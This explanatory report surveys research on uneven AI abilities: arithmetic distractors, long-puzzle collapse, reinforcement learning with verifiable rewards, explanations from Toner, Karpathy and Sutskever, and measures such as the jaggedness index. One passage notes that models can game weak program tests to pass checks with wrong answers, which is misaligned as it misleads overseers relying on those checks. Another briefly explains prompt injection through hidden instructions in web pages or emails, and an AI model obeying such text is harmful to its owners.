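Models were still sensitive to form in 2026, at least on a related task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count repeated items in a list. A representative frontier model was almost always exact up to 317 items and then failed. Many people would lose count sooner, but the limit also depended on how the list looked. One frontier model could count up to 89 repetitions of the letter *a* when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Across 77 models with optional reasoning, turning it on typically left the limit unchanged, though the models wrote 224 times as much text.

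### Word problems with one detail too many

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that many developers use to test models. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen them in training. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates. They used a program to fill in new names and numbers, generating 50 versions of each problem, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

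Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the names had a small effect and changing the numbers a larger one. A model's score could also vary a lot from one set of 100 problems to another, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Strong models' scores dropped less, and GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

The more famous test added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In an invented example, Ana buys 12 pencils on Monday and 18 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. She has 30 pencils, but a model trained on many problems that require subtracting a later number from the total may subtract the four and answer 26.

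Such sentences lowered scores by up to 65%. Showing the models several solved examples of the same question did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

The evidence from changing names and numbers has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a drop too large to attribute to chance in only eight. Five of those eight showed no reliable drop under any of four other prompt wordings. With just 100 original problems, each is worth a percentage point, so a few lucky answers can look like a real difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues' new versions also contained larger numbers on average than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, though they had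 tried to avoid this.

They did not retest the irrelevant sentences, and that result looks more robust. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used Bengali problems, irrelevant details lowered some ordinary models' scores by up to 40.7 points. Small reasoning models did much better but still lost 14 to 20 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined the internals of one small reasoning model and found that the model gave much more weight to the irrelevant words when it got the answer wrong.

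Most of the evidence on larger models comes from tests that use pictures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that GPT-5 (August 2025) mentioned a misleading detail in the picture far more often when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. That does not show how often such details mislead it. Researchers were still building new versions of the arithmetic test in September 2026. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes using a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write the irrelevant sentences.

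So stronger models resist distraction better, and small models had not overcome it by 2026. None of these results shows a late-2026 frontier model failing school arithmetic because of one irrelevant sentence. The original conclusion was also too strong, because schoolchildren also subtract numbers they should ignore, and most teachers would say they had reasoned badly, not that they were unable to reason.

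### Counting where lines cross

GPQA is a set of PhD-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that experts in the relevant fields scored 65% on it, and that the best model scored 39% at the benchmark's release in late 2023. By the autumn of 2024, several models had reached about 50%.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares that result with another from the same generation of models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. These models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would be able to do this within a year, and was sure that the child would not be answering PhD-level questions by then.

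The two tests use different kinds of input. The science questions are text, which is what these models mainly train on. The lines are an image, and a model can fail because its image processing loses the detail, however well it reasons about what is left. The result is therefore clearer evidence of poor image processing than of poor reasoning.

By 2026 such failures had become much less frequent, though the best evidence is indirect. The best models get nearly all the prompts right on Kelly and colleagues' elementary exam, which includes simple visual tasks such as counting mugs, though they still make mistakes on some variants. The evidence is indirect because counting line crossings may be harder or easier than counting mugs.

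### The collapse on long puzzles

In April 2025 Mollick called two new reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison 2025), meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but too unreliable to use without human expertise. Two months later *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, gave a much less favorable assessment of reasoning models. Several of the Apple researchers who wrote it had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

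"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Models had to write out every move. They did well with a few discs, but past a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them a solution method did not help. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and took it as a sign that the models' reasoning does not extend to harder problems of the same kind.

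In a short reply that month, Alex Lawsen objected to the method. Some of the larger puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution, yet the scoring marked the models wrong for not finding one. The longest Tower of Hanoi answers also ran into the limit on how much text a model can produce. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could handle a tower of 15 discs.

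Solution length is another reason to expect a collapse. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles it. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
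| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model that is equally accurate on every move would appear to lose the ability to solve the puzzle somewhere between 8 and 12 discs. A careful person writing out the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs would probably make a mistake too. The collapse is therefore better evidence about the model's reliability over many steps than about whether it understands the puzzle.

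But neither Lawsen's objections nor this calculation explains why, in the Apple researchers' tests, a model could write about 100 correct Tower of Hanoi moves yet go wrong within about five moves on a solvable river-crossing puzzle. Such a short answer cannot run into a length limit. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise with many worked solutions online, and larger river-crossing puzzles are rare, so this looks like the familiarity effect that McCoy and colleagues found. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for the non-general reading, though it received less attention than the collapse.

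Later models still make mistakes on long tasks if they have to write out every step. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models repetitive problems to solve without tools. They were accurate on short sequences but hit what the paper calls an accuracy cliff on longer ones. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models scored 17% to 45% on several kinds of long step-by-step task when they wrote out their reasoning, and 77% to 95% when they handed the steps to a tool. The dispute over whether tests should allow tools comes up again with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles below. The higher figures are more useful for predicting what a model can do in practice, since people can also use a computer for a 4,000-step calculation.

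### What happened to the failures

Karpathy's examples have held up worst as evidence of lasting limits. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone. However, developers may well have trained on such famous examples. The table sorts Karpathy's examples together with the results of the five experiments.

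| Failure | Where it stood by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing 9.11 with 9.9, and similar slips | Many have disappeared | Reasonable, but the examples were famous |
| Facts learned in only one direction | Unknown for frontier models | Tests of 2023 and 2024 models |
| Better results when the answer is likely text | Weaker, but probably not gone | A direct test in 2024, a related one in 2026 |
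| Lower scores when the numbers change | Largely a fault of the test | A careful repeat on 20 open models |
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Rarer in stronger models | Good for small models, thin for the largest |
| Miscounting line crossings | Probably rare | Indirect, from other simple visual tasks |
| Collapse on long puzzles | Partly a fault of the test; much reduced with tools | Good |

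The broadest claims drawn from these experiments, such as that language models cannot reason, have held up poorly, though the narrower findings about what causes errors have done better. Unfamiliar wording, misleading details and long chains of steps still caused errors in models from 2025 and 2026, even where the original examples no longer did.

In one new example, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Walking is good advice for almost any other errand of that length, and it had probably appeared in the training text many times.

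## Late 2025: explanations for why the abilities are uneven

A chatbot that advises walking to the repair shop without the car may never have been trained on similar questions, or it may be bad at applying what it has learned to new situations. In autumn 2025, three well-known people in the field gave general explanations for such mistakes. Toner listed several causes in a talk in early October, Karpathy wrote a series of short essays in November and December, and Sutskever gave his explanation in his November interview with Patel. Toner and Karpathy looked mainly at what developers can train a model to do and where people then use it, while Sutskever thought the models had a deeper weakness in how they learn.

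### How practice with a verifiable reward works

At the start of 2025, developers trained a language model in three stages: predicting text, imitating good answers, and learning from people's ratings. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) attributes most of that year's progress to a fourth stage, reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The models stayed about the same size, but the labs ran this new stage for much longer.

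One round works roughly like this.

1. The training software gives the model a problem that a machine can mark, such as a competition question whose answer is 42.
2. The model writes several attempts. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ignores the working.
4. The software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the parameters so that every step of a better-than-average attempt becomes more likely, and every step of a worse one less likely.

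Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt pushes the parameters with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one pushes the other way with a strength of 0.25. This is a simplified version of group relative policy optimization, the method behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A right attempt earns credit for every step, including any mistakes. Over many problems, though, useful steps appear in right answers more often than mistakes do.

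This training doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem. Karpathy points out that people couldn't really do so, because it is unclear what kind of reasoning suits a language model best. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back when an approach failed.

If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

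| Chance that a single attempt is right | Chance that at least one of eight is right |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

This kind of practice sharpens a skill the model already has to some degree, but does almost nothing for one it lacks. Long tasks make this worse. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever explained to Patel that in the simplest form of the method, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets any feedback. He expects developers to shorten the wait with a value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

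### Why mathematics and coding improved first

Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of which tasks AI will automate is whether a model can practise them. To practise, a model must be able to start again from scratch, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three requirements. For example, a model can discard a wrong proof without loss, and a computer can mark the next attempt immediately.

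Karpathy compares this with the 1980s, when the jobs most exposed to computers were those that followed exact rules people could write down, such as typing and bookkeeping. Developers can now automate tasks whose results they can verify. On tasks that nobody can verify, Karpathy thinks progress has to come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only a few checkable subjects: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games that can be won or lost. It also warns that a model may pass a check with a wrong answer, for instance by exploiting weak tests for a program. Karpathy's year-end review therefore goes too far in calling rewards based on such checks non-gameable.

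Verifiability also cannot be the whole explanation. Chess is very easy to check because the rules settle who won, yet general-purpose chatbots played it poorly for years. According to notes on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, GPT-4 reportedly played better than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had added chess games to its training text. Karpathy argued that companies also choose which skills to work on, and build more practice environments where there is money to be made. Programming is verifiable and valuable, and the web is full of code, so we cannot tell from models' early progress in programming which of the three factors mattered most.

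Models can practise on benchmarks, as they can on mathematics problems, because benchmarks have scoring rules. Karpathy thinks that teams at the labs inevitably build practice environments close to popular benchmarks, and said that he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. A high score may therefore show only that developers trained the model on similar tasks.

### Toner's list

Toner also starts with the difference between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. Nobody can quickly score a business strategy that will take years to play out. Her more everyday example is planning a child's summer, which involves different kinds of camp, reviews, and where the child's friends are going. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be difficult to write a program to grade the plan.

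One of Toner's examples, Project Vend, shows what an untrained area can look like. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for the company's employees, choosing the stock and setting prices. Toner was impressed that it worked at all. But when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said only that it would consider the offer, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

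Her other three causes concern the setting in which people use a model.

*Information that does not fit in the prompt.* A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so information about a particular workplace has to reach it as text or images. This is easy in programming, because a codebase is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward online systems, knows which official guidance is out of date, and knows whom to ask for an exception. Much of this knowledge is not written down, and a system built to handle the work at Georgetown would probably not work at another university.

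*Hostile users.* A research team that uses a model to analyse its own data has no reason to trick it, but an army or a company that puts a model on the open web has to expect people who will. One common trick is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's through the same channel, as text, and does not always keep them apart. A model can therefore do one job much more safely than another that needs equal skill.

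*Physical work.* Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment and replaces them when they do not quite work. She doubts that a system without decades of hands-on experience could give him the advice that a senior colleague can, even over a video call. Physical practice also meets Karpathy's requirements poorly, because a broken part does not reset itself and each attempt takes hours instead of seconds. Some laboratories are easier to automate, such as those that mix powders and measure the result by machine.

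These three causes are weaker evidence about intelligence than they seem. Even a brilliant person would struggle to work with Georgetown's grants office only by text message, and people fall for scams too. A model could be fully general and still be much more useful to a programmer than to a grants manager. But the comparison is not quite fair to people. Someone limited to text messages would ask around and still know the answers a year later, while a model with fixed parameters needs someone to keep notes for it.

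Toner expects the unevenness to last because these conditions differ so much from task to task and will not all improve at the same speed. Many people she talks to expect the opposite. Some imagine a "drop-in remote worker" that can take over any desk job, or AI that automates AI research and then fixes its own weaknesses. Toner grants that they may be right, and that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, but her argument is about the order and the timing. She compares the period ahead to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will eventually even out, but until then the fluid forms swirls and hot spots that matter a lot to anyone inside it.

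### Weak perception and hidden letters

Some failures occur when the model takes in the question, before it begins to reason. Toner describes AI Village, a project that gives leading models their own computers and a shared goal. A Gemini model that was selling merchandise there wrote a blog post complaining that the publish button on its web store did not respond. The button worked, but Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

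*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of weakness with 388 picture questions that need very little language, such as spotting the odd one out or following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On one set of questions, which required following lines to see what connects to what, it scored 13.2% and adults scored 89.5%.

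Chen and colleagues think that the models rely on language to make up for poor vision. A person can trace a line with a finger, but a model that answers in words has to turn the path into a description, which loses the exact shape. They also cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on a college-level test of picture questions without seeing the pictures, so a good score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model sees well.

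These models were from late 2025. Simple visual mistakes became rarer over the next year, but in July 2026, after several hours of informal testing, the screenwriter John August still found frontier models very bad at jigsaw puzzles (John August, *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, 2026).

Text has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Models read it in chunks called tokens, which gave GPT-3 trouble with words spelled backwards. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses tokens to explain why chatbots could not count the *r*'s in "strawberry".

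Tokenization is an incomplete explanation for miscounted letters, because it makes counting them harder for a model to learn but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could store the number of *r*'s in each token and add them up. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so the table of counts is too.

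Models still fail at some tasks of this kind. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested 11 model setups on letter-level tasks, and none could reliably copy the text between two given positions. Letting the models reason first helped on some tasks but not others, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognising palindromes by 6.6 points.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy explains why such small gaps persist by comparing the pressures that shape animals and language models. An animal has to cope with many different tasks in a dangerous world, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution favours general ability. A language model learns from imitating text, from rewards on chosen problems and from users' approval, and little happens if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". In 2024 Karpathy thought the failures were not fundamental. By late 2025 he described the models as a new kind of intelligence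 whose unevenness follows from how people make them, though he still expected fast progress.

### How uneven data produces uneven skill

A model's training material is uneven too, and the clearest example is the network that Bhatia trained on the 15 puzzle. As the opening section described, it solved 99.9% of random boards but failed on a board one move from completion. The details of its training explain the gap.

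Bhatia's puzzle language has 17 symbols, one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then the number of the tile that moves at each step, and ends with the full stop. A conventional algorithm, the teacher, worked out the solutions. The network was not given the rules, and before training most of its moves were physically impossible. After training it could solve a new board in, for example, 88 moves. It departed from the teacher four times in 3,000 test boards, twice by mistake and twice by taking a different route that also worked.

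Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is about a 72% chance that none of a million sentences started from such a board. Bhatia found that the network was nearly perfect at difficulties where training boards were plentiful, but its accuracy fell steeply on easier boards.

This is strange because every solution passes through a nearly solved board just before its last move, so the network had processed such boards a million times. But the sentence contains only the starting board, and at the end of a solution the network has to work out the position from that board and all the moves since. It did this almost perfectly when its own play had led to the position, but it failed when the same position came at the start of a sentence. A child who can finish a puzzle can also finish one that somebody else has nearly finished, but the network's skill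 did not carry over between the two ways of presenting the position. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented celebrities, the model could similarly use a fact only in the direction it had learned it.

Adding nearly solved boards to the training data would very likely fix this network, but a learner who had grasped the rules would not have needed those examples.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines the internals of small networks to find out what they learned from a game in which four records each add a weight to one of five slots. The network has to make a prediction about the next board. The correct prediction depends on the total in slot 1 and on what happened on earlier boards, but not on the other four totals. After training, the networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the level Tsiokos had set as good enough, but some predictions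 were badly wrong on specially built sequences.

Tsiokos then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal states to see which totals it could recover. It recovered the slot 1 total 97% to 98% of the time and the others only 5% to 10%. The networks also tended to misjudge boards where slot 1 was so close to a cutoff that a small difference in weight changed the answer. They had learned addition only to the extent that it improved their predictions. This does not explain all the failures, since some remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a large model.

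Uneven data affects full-size models as well. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published all the data they used to turn it into an assistant. The paper traces several of the model's odd behaviours to simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation in the data or a few narrow examples that stood in for a broad idea.

### Sutskever's explanation

Sutskever starts from a puzzle that uneven data does not obviously explain. The models of 2025 did very well on hard tests, but they had much less economic effect than you would expect from their scores, and they made mistakes that no one with those scores should make. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When asked to fix the second bug, it brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating.

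He offers two possible reasons. The first, which he calls whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second is that companies take ideas for training from the tests they want to do well on, and the resulting skills do not carry over well to other tasks. Patel comments that the real cheats are the researchers, who focus too much on the tests.

Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorising every technique, with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says the models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

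He also argues that the difference comes from the method of learning, not from a head start from evolution. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, as Moravec also thought, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming. If people still learn these reliably from few examples, they probably have a better way of learning in general. One weakness of this argument is that people may use older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, when they program, so they may not start a new subject from zero.

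The bug example quickly became dated. In his 2026 talk, Karpathy's standard example of what models do well was restructuring a 100,000-line program. Sutskever's broader claim does not depend on the bug example, but he supported it with analogies and called it obvious, and offered no measurements. GPT-6 Astra's human-level efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles is now strong evidence against a large human lead in learning at least one kind of unfamiliar task.

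### Undertrained, or unable to generalise?

If Karpathy is right that abilities peak where developers train, then models are weak mostly in areas where nobody has trained them yet. Developers can train in those areas next, which seems to support the scattered-gaps reading. But if each weak area needs its own training, then the model is not transferring skill from one area to another, which is Sutskever's complaint. Patel put nearly this choice to Sutskever, between adding more practice environments and looking for a method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in others.

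Both sides expect training to close a gap, so two other measurements would tell us more. One is whether untrained related skills also improve, for example whether practice at counting mugs helps with counting spoons, and then with reading a bar chart. The other is whether each new gap takes less training to close than the last. A model that needs 1,000 examples for the first gap, 300 for the second and 90 for the third is becoming a more general learner, while one that needs 1,000 every time is not, even if it acquires many skills.

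Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the first kind of test on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each, varying the subject and the kind of reward.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
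| Conversation, scored by a network trained on human preferences | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The scores are percentages on the benchmarks MATH500, HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2. Training on mathematics improved coding by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. Practising conversation improved coding just as much, which suggests that neither kind of practice taught the model to program. More likely, it had already learned to program from its training text, and either kind of practice helped it use what it knew. If so, the gain from mathematics is not the spread of skill that Sutskever thinks is missing, although it looks like it.

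On open-ended requests, by contrast, practice with an automatic check left the score low whichever questions the model practised on. Another model that had trained on 46 times as many checked questions did no better, at 30.3. A few hours of training on conversation doubled the score, so a little training of the right kind closed the gap, but general practice did not. The result also shows that a model can practise a task without an automatic check, as long as another network can score the results. It is less clear whether that would work for Toner's business strategies, because a network that has learned what people like to read has not learned which strategies succeed.

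*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers more combinations. The researchers trained a specialist in each of four areas, including mathematics, code and database queries, and proved a bound on how well it would do in each of the others. In nine of the twelve pairings, the specialist had a better bound than the untrained model. Training on mathematics helped in the other three areas, but training in those areas did little or nothing for mathematics, and database queries made it slightly worse. So skill spreads unevenly, and neither reading predicts this pattern especially well.

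The unevenness also depends on what developers choose to train on. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the training settings fixed and changed only the data. Training on data that resembled a benchmark raised scores on narrow tests but held back broader ability, while models trained on data with wider coverage generalised better. If the labs do train towards benchmarks, as Karpathy and Sutskever both suspect, some of the poor generalisation Sutskever sees results from the companies' priorities and might shrink if those priorities changed.

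Nobody outside the labs can measure whether gaps in frontier models are getting easier to close, because developers seldom publish what they trained on or how much of it they needed. The public record also overrepresents gaps that took special effort to close, since a company working on one hires people, buys practice environments and perhaps announces the improvement. Gaps that close without special effort usually go unnoticed.

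## 2025 and 2026: putting a number on unevenness

From late 2025, several groups outside the labs tested finished models and tried to express their unevenness as a number. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released *A Definition of AGI*, the best-known attempt. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models.

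### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as their standard and tested models against it using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built this theory over about a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and those into narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze.

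Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total, and divided the points among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as an AGI. The paper describes the tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for a company to train on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals.

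| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that has to meet several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
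| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but did not improve on storage, retrieval or speed. Both models scored zero on storage, which requires a model to keep something after a conversation ends, such as a customer's preferred format for a balance sheet. Both also earned none of the four retrieval points for accuracy, because they often made things up.

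Users can work around the missing storage by putting everything relevant into the prompt, sometimes a whole codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using working memory in place of long-term memory. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and does not scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally but accept that other weights would be reasonable. Small changes to the weights make little difference to the score. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51% instead of 57%. But it would score 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, and 30% on working memory, storage, retrieval, vision and speed alone. A reader could fairly judge GPT-5 close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on whether they think intelligence is mostly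 knowledge and skill with symbols or mostly memory and perception.

Adding up the scores creates a different problem, because strengths offset weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

Dhar and colleagues make a similar objection to any average. A system that fails only on trivial tasks could have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They propose measuring how widely a system's successes spread across difficulty levels, treating a small spread as a sign of generality. Taken literally, their formula penalises ability, because a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a wider spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 2, and so would count as less general.

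### The jaggedness index

In January 2026 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure the unevenness directly. Their index takes three steps.

1. For each task, compare the model with people. Subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x*, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person.
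2. Limit extreme values. Any z-score above 3 becomes 3, and any below −3 becomes −3.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the model's limited z-scores across all *N* tasks.

In symbols, with *z′* for a limited z-score and *z̄′* for the average of them all,

$$z'_i = \max\left(-3,\ \min\left(3,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right), \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}.$$

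Subtracting the human average accounts for people's own uneven abilities. If people and the model both do much worse on one task than another, the model's z-scores on the two tasks can be equal.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models and two tests: the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning.

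| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual reasoning z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, or (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The index fell by about 0.6 between the two models because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics, and Morris and colleagues interpret this as the profile getting smoother.

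### The index as a measure of distance

The index measures only how much the z-scores differ from one another, so a fall in the index does not by itself show progress towards general intelligence. It is zero for a model that trails people by the same margin at everything, and also for one that leads by the same margin. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using the index alongside other measures of progress.

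Capping the z-scores keeps the index from becoming extremely large on tasks that almost no person can do, but it also understates large peaks. A model that matched the top 0.1% of people at mathematics and one that also proved famous open conjectures would both get a z-score of about 3. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful level, such as the top 1% of people.

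In the paper's own example, though, the tests' maximum scores limit the peaks before the formula does. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still have an index of 0.47. These ceilings also affect the trend, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could raise the mathematics z-score by at most 0.51 but the visual one by up to 2.59. Some of the smoothing between the two models therefore comes from the mathematics test's ceiling.

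The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from an expert group, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from people in general. Most adults would get few AIME questions right, if any, so comparing the models with them would probably raise both mathematics z-scores to the limit of 3. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

Adding a task can change the index even more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview trailed adults by about 44 points on the BabyVision picture questions described above. If adults' scores have a standard deviation below about 15 points, the model's z-score on these questions is −3. Adding that z-score to the model's two existing ones would raise the index from 0.91 to 2.19.

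Easy tasks affect the index especially strongly because people's scores on them hardly vary. If people average 98% on a test of everyday tasks, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scores 92% gets a z-score of −3. If the model also scores 92% on a hard exam where people average 50% with a standard deviation of 20, its z-score there is 2.1. The index is then 2.55, even though the model scored 92% on both tests. This fits the ordinary meaning of jagged, since the model does worse than people on the easy test and better on the hard one. But a few badly written questions on the easy test could greatly change the result.

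Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of task list without settling which to use: cognitive abilities like those listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the tasks people use AI for. A cognitive list is short enough to read at a glance but may miss skills that people lack. One database of practical skills has about 14,000 entries, so any short selection from it would be partly arbitrary.

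### Why the floor sets the level

Morris and colleagues judge progress towards AGI by a model's floor, its level on its weakest abilities, because generality means competence across a broad range of tasks, and excelling at one task does not make a model competent at others. They also think a low floor limits what a model can do with its strongest abilities. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but has almost no memory or ability to plan is unlikely to have much effect on society.

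In the example, the floor is a model's worst result on the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's floor put it in about the bottom 16% of people, and Gemini 3 Pro's was better than the results of about two-thirds of people. The floor shows that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the typical person on both tests, which neither an average nor the index could show.

Morris and colleagues don't think the floor is enough by itself, because a system with high peaks could transform some industries, or create serious dangers, long before its floor reaches human level. They therefore want researchers to report the floor, the profile and the index together.

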